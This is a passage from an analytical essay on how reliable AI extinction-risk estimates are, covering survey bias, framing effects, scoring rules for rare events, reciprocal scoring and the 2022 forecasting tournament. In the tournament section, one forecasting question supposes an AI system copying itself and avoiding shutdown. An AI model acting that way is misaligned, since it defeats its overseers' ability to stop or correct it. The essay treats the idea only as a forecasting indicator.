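If the response rate (r) is 15% and the responders' average answer (A) is 16.2%, responders contribute 2.4 percentage points to the average for everyone surveyed. The non-responders' average (B) could in principle be anything from 0% to 100%, so the average for everyone could be anywhere from 2.4% to 87.4%. The median could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because non-responders are a large majority.

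Neither extreme is plausible, but a moderate difference between respondents and non-respondents would still matter. If the non-respondents' average were half the respondents', the average for everyone would be 9.3%. An even smaller difference could move the median. According to AI Impacts, the 45th percentile of the extinction answers was 5%, so at most 45% of respondents answered below 5%. If 51% of non-respondents would have answered below 5%, the median for everyone would also be below 5%, though perhaps not far below.

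To limit this bias, Grace and colleagues described the topic in their invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and sent at least four reminders. They also looked up public information on 369 responders and 589 non-responders. People in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The shortage of industry researchers probably made little difference, because the median answer was 5% among both academics and industry researchers. Researchers who had studied in Asia also responded less often than average, but their median was 10%, so more replies from them would have raised the estimates.

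This comparison can't detect differences of opinion within a group. An engineer who deletes the survey email because the topic seems silly looks the same in public records as one who is too busy to reply.

The best evidence against the charge of alarmism is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so people with a special interest in AI risk can't have produced that figure. Skeptics might still have declined to take the survey, but there is little sign that the extinction questions made people quit, since 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end.

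Other surveys have had worse problems. AI Impacts puts the response rate of the London survey at 4%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organizers of an event at Harvard asked their audience a version of the first extinction question. The average answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced since the researchers were surveyed, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are also unlikely to be typical.

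In 2023, about 38% of respondents, or roughly a thousand published AI researchers, put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome. Whatever the non-responders think, that is enough to refute the claim that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously. Refuting that claim is one of Grace's main reasons for running the surveys.

### The same question in different words

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how a question is asked. Grace and colleagues tested for this when they asked how soon machines would outperform people. They asked half the respondents for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They gave the other half fixed dates and asked for the probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied 34 years. If the respondents had settled beliefs, both methods would have produced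 the same forecast.

They also asked some respondents about machines that could do every task and others about machines that could do every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the forecast dates for the two should be close. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of automating every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) published the raw answers, and the medians show both effects.

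| What machines can do | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% |

If the answers in the top row were consistent, the 30% would be 50%.

Differences other than wording may explain part of the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about four specific jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, which may have reminded people how hard some work is to automate. But 69 years is a large gap for these differences to explain, and in 2022 the gap was 104 years.

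Readers rarely see this disagreement. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the later date for occupations. He prefers to combine the two sets of answers into one forecast, which reaches 50% in 2073, because otherwise people can pick the date that suits them.

The extinction questions have a similar problem. Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment through AI by any route. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave a median of 10%, while those asked the general question gave 5%. The same thing happened in 2022. The estimates for loss of control are probably higher because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

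Grace and colleagues cite a study that found an even larger effect. College graduates' estimates of existential risk fell by a factor of nearly a million when the question gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers would be so easily swayed, since someone who believed the risk was one in a million and felt obliged to give a whole percentage would write 0% or 1%, and many respondents gave figures well above 5%. This is a good answer to the suggestion that respondents merely rounded up, but it is less convincing if they had no figure in mind before being asked.

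Readers can also misunderstand a question that the respondents understood. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had most resembled a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then changed its wording after critics complained. The two are different because a panelist could be certain both that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and that those people would be wrong.

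Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on these dates "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree. The evidence supports the purist, because many respondents seem to work out an answer on the spot, and the question influences their answer. AI Impacts points out that the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but asking the same question in the same way can produce the same bias each time. Five percent is also a natural answer for anyone who thinks something is unlikely but doesn't want to rule it out, like titotal's friend who gave that figure for an eruption at Yellowstone.

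The surveys are better at showing changes in opinion. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the forecast for occupations 48 years earlier, while the wording stayed almost the same. Grace and colleagues added four more conferences and journals in 2023, but respondents from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the full sample. Researchers had evidently changed their minds between the two surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

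### Who becomes an expert, and which arguments they hear

Even a survey with a 100% response rate would cover only people who had chosen to work on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. That could bias estimates of the danger upward, because researchers who expect very powerful machines soon have already accepted one premise of the argument for catastrophe. It could also bias them downward, because researchers who expect those machines to do mostly good will give low figures.

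Selection is stronger among people who work on AI safety. In February 2026, 59 people who attended a summit on existential risks gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They have thought about the question more than almost anyone, but many of them chose this work because they were already worried, and people who consider the risk negligible are unlikely to choose it.

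The arguments that experts hear are selected too. Sempere's *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* points out that a small, intelligent community has spent a lot of time producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community has worked as hard on the opposite case. Sempere belongs to Samotsvety, the forecasting team that Alexander cites, and quotes a teammate's comparison with Christian apologists, who have answers ready for every common objection and feel that they win every debate, partly because few people argue against them full-time.

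According to the teammate, a person whose first reaction is that the risk is below one in a million will usually do something else. If someone presses them for a reason, they may give a weak one that the specialists can easily answer. Their case might be much stronger if they too had spent years studying the risk. Sempere adds that newcomers tend to doubt for different reasons, so an advocate can persuade them one at a time without facing all the objections together.

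In the 2023 results, respondents who had thought a lot about AI's social impacts gave a median extinction risk of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about them. The difference is hard to interpret. Careful thought may reveal the danger, but worried people may also think about it more, or people who read about the subject may mostly find arguments from one side.

The objection is a reason to discount the impression that one side is winning the argument, but it doesn't show that this side is wrong. Sempere's teammate acknowledges that defenders of evolution also built up a large stock of ready answers to creationists, and they were right. Skeptics of AI risk have written detailed arguments too, such as Belrose and Pope's against the counting argument. Sempere himself still puts the chance of doom at around 10%. He is mainly criticizing people who put the chance of catastrophe within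 our lifetimes at 70% or more.

There are also reasons to expect selection toward low estimates. People who build AI have salaries, shares and reputations that depend on it, which gives them a motive to discount its dangers. Those who become frightened enough may quit. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, for example, presumably lowered the average p(doom) of the remaining staff slightly. The matching medians for industry and academia in 2023 suggest that working for a company makes little difference, but an academic's career can depend on AI too. Sempere also sees a problem with using industry researchers as a check on the safety community, because the community's arguments may already have influenced them.

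These biases could partly cancel out, but nobody knows how large any of them is.

### What the average hides

Shendruk argues that combining experts' estimates just turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". This goes too far, because averaging does remove errors that point in different directions. It can't remove an error that everyone shares. The answers to the first extinction question had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so the standard error of their mean was

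23 / √1,321 ≈ 0.6 percentage points

The standard error measures how much the mean would vary by chance from one sample of similar respondents to another. Surveying a million respondents would make it almost zero, but the mean would still be wrong if they had all accepted the same bad argument.

An average can also misrepresent a group. The mean answer to the first extinction question was more than three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. If nine people put a risk at 0.1% and one puts it at 90%, the mean is about 9%, which none of them believes. The mean would be about the same if all ten said 9%, but then there would be no disagreement to investigate.

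Real answers can be even more scattered. titotal plotted the individual forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 that participants gave in a 2022 tournament. Among 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate was 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. The 29 AI experts were closer together, but apart from two outliers, their answers were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Their answers for extinction by 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. He found that differences within a group were usually far larger than differences between group medians.

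Forecasts of when AI will arrive also vary widely. Adamczewski found that many respondents put the chance that machines could do every occupation by 2080 or 2100 near 0%, while many others put it near 100%. For the automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. Adamczewski recommends publishing the range alongside any average.

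The researchers seem not to realize how divided they are. Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much".

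## Can skill at predicting rare catastrophes be measured?

People whose estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of a thousand can't all be good at estimating it. For elections and wars, the standard way to measure forecasting skill is to collect many forecasts from each person, wait for the outcomes, and score the forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this can't work for very rare events, because someone who greatly overestimates their probability will score almost the same as someone who doesn't. They support this with a calculation, but its result depends heavily on how the test is designed.

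### How to grade a probability

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define the two best-known rules as penalties, so lower scores are better. If q is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Brier score = (q − x)²

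logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

| Forecast of rain | Brier, if it rains | Brier, if it stays dry | Log, if it rains | Log, if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Statisticians call a rule proper if forecasters can expect the lowest penalty by stating what they really believe. Someone who believes the chance of rain is p but says q expects a Brier score of

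p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), and the other term is zero only if q equals p, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. The log score is also proper. A simpler rule, which uses the absolute difference between q and x as the penalty, is not proper. Under that rule, a person who believes the probability is 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

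Even under a proper scoring rule, a prize can discourage honest forecasts. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes the football prediction tournaments of the mathematics department at York. If only the winner gets a prize, players just behind the leader have a reason to exaggerate their last few forecasts and hope to get lucky.

Luck also matters more than most people expect. MacKay calculates that over 100 matches, a player who says 60% for matches that are really even has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 matches, the chance is 2%. MacKay won the 2010 tournament by 0.002 points, about a tenth of a convincing lead, and attributes the win to luck.

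### Why rare events are harder

Performance on everyday questions can easily outweigh performance on questions about rare events in an average Brier score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that are close to coin tosses and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses averages about 0.125. Another who is fairly good at the coin tosses but has no insight into the rare events gets a better (lower) average of about 0.10.

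Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability, but while F reports them exactly, G never reports less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor find that for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better average score, each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts with the log score, or about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that a tendency to overestimate tail risks (risks from rare events) is "simply empirically undetectable".

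These numbers depend on e, the lowest probability that G will state. F and G differ only on events less likely than e, which make up a fraction e of the total. On those events, F's expected advantage is proportional to e with the log score and e² with the Brier score, so across all events it is proportional to e² and e³ respectively. Luck gives each forecaster's scores a variance of about 0.1, so the average over N forecasts has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N). For F's advantage to be detectable despite this variation, N must be proportional to 1/e⁴ with the log score and 1/e⁶ with the Brier score. When e is 0.01, these are a hundred million and a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the constants, and including them raises the figures to about two billion and two trillion.

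### Giving both forecasters the same questions

These figures assume that F and G forecast different events. Almost all the noise then comes from luck on the 99% of questions where they would have agreed. If they answer the same questions, they get identical scores on every event with a true probability of at least 1%, so luck on those events doesn't affect the difference between their scores. Waghmare and Ziegel describe comparing forecasters on the same questions as the usual way to judge them against each other.

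Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out this case. The derivation below doesn't come from any published source, so readers may want to check it.

Take an event whose true probability p is less than e. If it doesn't happen, F's log penalty is smaller than G's by about e − p. If it does happen, F's penalty is larger by ln(e/p). F's expected advantage is therefore about

e − p − p ln(e/p)

If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and e, this averages e/2 − e/4 = e/4. The variance comes almost entirely from the few events that do happen, and is the average of p[ln(e/p)]², which is also about e/4. Over n such questions, F's total advantage has a mean of ne/4 and a standard deviation of √(ne/4). F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the mean is z = 1.645 standard deviations above zero:

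ne/4 = z√(ne/4), so n = 4z²/e

For e = 0.01, this is about 1,100 questions. If the true probabilities are spread between 0 and 1, only a fraction e of the questions help, and the number needed is 4z²/e², or about 108,000. For the Brier score, the same steps with MacKay's formula for the variance of the difference between two forecasters give 3z²/e and 3z²/e² for the two cases.

| Test | Log score | Brier score |
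|---|---|---|
| Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Same questions, true probabilities from 0 to 1 | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| Same questions, true probabilities all below 1% | about 1,100 | about 810 |

The derivation treats F's total advantage as normally distributed, which is a rough approximation when only five or six of the 1,100 events are likely to happen. A more exact calculation for the log score, which treats the number of events as a Poisson variable, gives F a 93% chance of being ahead after 1,100 questions and a 95% chance after about 1,400. Being ahead is also a low standard of proof, and F would need roughly 2,500 questions to have a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant lead.

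So researchers could detect G's habit with a few thousand well-chosen questions, which would be a large but feasible project. Existing tournaments were not designed to do this. According to *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), the tournaments that made superforecasters famous asked just over 400 questions in four years, and the organizers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. F and G would give the same answers to all of those questions. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested whether their methods produce people who can handle tail risks, and they expect the benefits of those methods to shrink toward zero as events become rarer.

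Earthquake forecasters already work with very low probabilities, and they often have to accept that the data can't settle a disagreement. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one model assigns each of 10,000 map cells a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and another assigns a third of that. Under the paper's method, more than 12 earthquakes would favor the higher forecast, fewer than two would favor the lower, and any number in between would favor neither. If the higher forecast were exactly right, the expected number of earthquakes would be only ten, and the chance of more than 12 would be about one in five.

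### What non-events can show

We can also test a forecaster without comparing them to a rival. Suppose someone gives each of n independent events a 1% chance, and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the probability of this would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299, so about 300 non-events count against the stated 1%. For any small probability p, the number needed is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It would take about three million non-events to count against a stated chance of one in a million.

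Narayanan and Kapoor ask whom to trust if one forecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and another puts it at one in a million. Suppose both gave these probabilities to each of a long series of smaller events. After 300 non-events, the evidence would favor the lower forecast by about 20 to 1. A single event would favor the higher forecast by 10,000 to 1, enough to outweigh more than 900 non-events.

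This assumes that the events are independent, which rare disasters seldom are. If 300 similar banks each have a 1% chance of failing this year, most years will have no failures, and then a financial crisis will bring down dozens at once. In the extreme case where the banks all fail or survive together, the 300 forecasts provide only as much information as one. A year with no failures would then be 99% likely even if the forecasts were right. A good test would need events from many unrelated fields, spread over several years.

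Even then, skill might not carry over to extinction. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, an excellent record on elections is no reason to believe a forecaster about an alien landing. A person who can tell a 0.1% chance of a bank failure from a 1% chance has shown skill where there are plenty of data. We might learn more from a bad record. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of hundreds of unrelated disasters and none of them happened, we would have some reason to discount their 1% for extinction.

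Nassim Taleb, who studies extreme events, objects to practicing on smaller disasters at all. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, argue that skill at yes-or-no questions says little about how bad a disaster will be. If X is the size of the loss, the expected loss from events larger than some threshold K is

K × P(X > K) + ∫ₖ^∞ P(X > x) dx

A yes-or-no forecast gives only the probability that a loss will cross a threshold. If the chance of a loss larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x^1.2, losses that cross the threshold exceed it by five times its size on average, so most of the expected loss from these events comes from the excess, which the forecast leaves out. This is a serious problem for forecasting the death toll of a war or pandemic, but less of one for p(doom) in the strict sense, because extinction either happens or doesn't.

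Asking people to forecast the full range of possible losses doesn't entirely solve the problem. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that two forecasts can get almost the same expected score under any proper scoring rule while disagreeing completely about the most extreme outcomes. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) replies that the same is true of ordinary properties such as the variance, because no score can assess forecasts of outcomes beyond the range of the data.

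### Forecasts near zero

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring encourages people to give high estimates of tail risks. Under log scoring, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens, and no later success can make up for it, while overestimating a rare event lowers the score only slightly each time. They conclude that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should choose one near the top.

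Forecasting zero is dangerous under the log score, but smaller underestimates add surprisingly little to the expected penalty. Suppose the true probability is 0.1%. A forecast of 1% adds 0.0067 to the expected penalty, while a forecast of 0.01% adds only 0.0014, so overestimating tenfold adds almost five times as much as underestimating tenfold. An underestimate would have to be more than two thousand times too low to add as much as the 1% forecast. The Brier score favors rounding down even more. Serafini and colleagues point out that a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability.

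A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for reporting the mean of the probabilities they consider possible, which can be close to the top of the range. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 10,000 or one in 100 should report about 0.34%, although the median is 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median may better match what we mean by a person's true belief, but the mean is the overall chance of the event, as in Bates's simulation, so the rule hasn't inflated the forecast.

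Winner-takes-all prizes encourage forecasters to understate the chance of rare events. If an event has a 0.1% chance, a forecaster who says 0.01% will beat an honest rival 999 times out of 1,000. The incentive is stronger for extinction, because forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, so the best-scoring forecast is zero.

### Paying people to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring is one way to score forecasts of rare catastrophes without relying on the outcome. Organizers divide forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to settle on.

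*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. In each case, nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modeling, they have to do it too in order to win. The example also assumes that everyone who does the modeling will reach the same answer.

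Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 by asking 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group only by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy. This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder. But the panel had a proven record on short-range questions, and useful evidence was easy to find online.

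The researchers then asked two teams of experienced forecasters how 13 policies would affect American Covid deaths. The teams didn't communicate, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Their combined forecast of 280,000 total deaths for 2020 was much too low, as the actual figure was almost 379,000. Agreement between two teams may result from accuracy or from reading the same news. In a later survey, seven of 19 participants admitted they had sometimes reported something other than what they believed, though they said the difference was small.

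In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed using reciprocal scoring for existential risks, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did so in 2022. Karger said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *#200*) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's estimates might be too high or too low.

The method also encourages herding. A forecaster who privately believes 5% but expects the other group's median to be 1% will earn the most by saying 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the tournament's published medians now give future participants an obvious number to converge on, especially as there is so little evidence that might lead them to a different one. Estimates could move closer together over the years without anyone learning more about AI. Organizers could try to recruit people who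 haven't seen the earlier results, but anyone who knows the subject well has probably seen them.

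## What did forecasting tournaments on AI risk find, and how did practice change?

The largest forecasting tournament on human extinction took place in 2022. Its organizers wanted to know whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could persuade one another, and whether the most accurate short-range forecasters shared a view of the long-range risks. Four months of discussion changed few minds, and the most accurate short-range forecasters held no distinctive view of the long-range risks. The researchers have since changed how they ask about AI, and in 2026 they began asking AI systems their questions too.

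### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They used reciprocal scoring for questions about 2100, since the outcomes aren't known yet.

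| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

Experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on extinction from AI, where the experts' median probability was about eight times the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also covers the risk of a catastrophe from any cause, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For that risk, the experts' median was only about twice the superforecasters'.

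*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. This would be strange if the participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes' theorem, because they had months to share what they knew and a reason to share it. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

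The difference between short-range and long-range forecasts has a more charitable explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it outperforms people at nearly everything should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The worried participants' errors in predicting other people's forecasts are harder to excuse, since reciprocal scoring gave them a reason to get those right. But no outcome was about to prove the superforecasters wrong either, which could also explain why they refused to change their forecasts.

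Not all good forecasters give low estimates of AI risk. A reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* pointed out that 13 members of Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. This suggests that the tournament might have produced a different median if the organizers had recruited other skilled generalists. The 25% doesn't contradict the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, because a takeover need not kill everyone.

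### Eight weeks of arguing about AI

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller follow-up on AI risk alone, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The organizers recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. Because the organizers chose people who disagreed, the groups' estimates aren't evidence of what experts or superforecasters think in general.

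At the start, the median skeptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many of those who had changed their estimates said the discussion wasn't the reason. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, so lack of effort doesn't explain why the gap stayed so wide. Each group could also summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of it either. However, one reader noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the worried group's own first point, that survival requires many things to go right.

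Participants also searched for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer to one of the top cruxes was expected to close only 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between the median pair of opponents, or about 5%.

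Probability theory limits how much forecasters can expect any such question to change their estimates. A skeptic who puts the catastrophe at 0.12% and gives a warning event a 10% chance can't plan to raise their estimate above 1.2% if the event happens, because a 10% chance of a 1.2% risk already accounts for the whole 0.12%. A skeptic prepared to jump to 20% must give the event a chance of 0.6% or less. So skeptics must think any event that would convert them is very unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly argue that if people could expect a single question to settle a large disagreement, they would already disagree less.

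Expectations about the period after 2030 explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the worried group. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, of a broader set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, which included extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being.

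The forecasts don't support the conclusion that the two groups differ only about timing. If the skeptics' 30% came from a constant annual risk, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%, more than twenty times their forecast of 0.12%. The rest of the difference must come from the wider set of outcomes, or from the skeptics expecting the risk to stay low for a long time and then rise.

Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to habits of thought that have little to do with AI. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and it gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. A commenter suggested that anyone predicting a break with history needs such arguments, whatever their temperament. Another replied that this doesn't make the arguments more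 reliable, and that people whose case fails to persuade good forecasters should become less sure of it.

How much less sure to be depends on whether the forecasters' skill extends to AI. Nobody could say in 2023, because hardly any of the tournament's questions about AI had been resolved.

### How the short-range questions turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts. The AI results were the most striking. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, as summarized in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

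| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Taken alone, each of the four results favors the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The combined ratio would be about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but faster progress in general would have raised all four scores, so the true ratio could be closer to that of a single result. That is still evidence for the experts, but it isn't enough to outweigh a generalist's long record.

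The experts also did worse than the superforecasters where technology progressed more slowly than both groups expected. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Some of the experts' success on AI may therefore have come from a general optimism about technology that happened to be right about AI.

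Overall, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules predict these well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the rule that extended the trend.

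The institute then checked whether participants' short-range accuracy correlated with their estimates of the various long-range risks, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. This is the best test so far of whether someone's forecasting record should make us trust their p(doom), and it supports neither side.

The test was a weak one, however. A participant's score on 38 questions depends heavily on luck, and luck hides real correlations. If ρ is the true correlation between skill and views on risk, and R is the share of the variation in scores that reflects skill, the correlation we can expect to observe is

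ρ × √R

If R were 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation that can be distinguished from zero with a sample of 169 people. The scores also covered climate, energy and weapons, and skill at forecasting hydrogen prices may not carry over to AI. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

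Most later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a range of predictions with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who was one of the forecasters, gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open mathematical problem by the end of 2027, but reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

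Most of these forecasters were right, though, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Forecasting extinction requires predicting AI's effects on the world, which is a different task from predicting its capabilities. The skeptics of 2023 already expected very capable AI this century, so faster progress doesn't refute their main reasons for skepticism. But it does make a delay of several centuries before AI displaces humans less plausible.

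### Asking better questions

The researchers knew before the tournament began that its format was poorly suited to forecasting extinction. In March 2022, Karger and colleagues wrote that feedback on such forecasts comes slowly and that good short-range indicators are hard to find. Most of the changes in practice since then began with forecasting researchers' criticisms of their own work, not with the later criticisms by Narayanan and Kapoor or Shendruk.

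One change was to look systematically for observable indicators. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters between 2022 and 2023. They asked each person to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that person's estimate of the risk of human extinction (a population below 5,000) from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen.

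McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which combines the size of a possible change of mind with the chance of its happening. The Brier score gives a simple way to see how this works. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 0.4%, gives a warning event a 10% chance, and would raise the estimate to 2% if the event happened. To be consistent, they must lower it to about 0.22% if it doesn't. Learning the answer would reduce their expected Brier penalty for the extinction forecast by

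0.1 × (0.02 − 0.004)² + 0.9 × (0.0022 − 0.004)² ≈ 0.000028

Learning for certain whether extinction will happen would reduce the forecast's expected squared error by 0.004 × 0.996, or about 0.004. Learning whether an event that would raise the estimate fivefold will happen provides only about 0.7% of that reduction.

McCaslin and colleagues also expressed their scores as a percentage of the maximum. They compared 13 of the new questions with the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two public platforms. The table lists the top five from each set.

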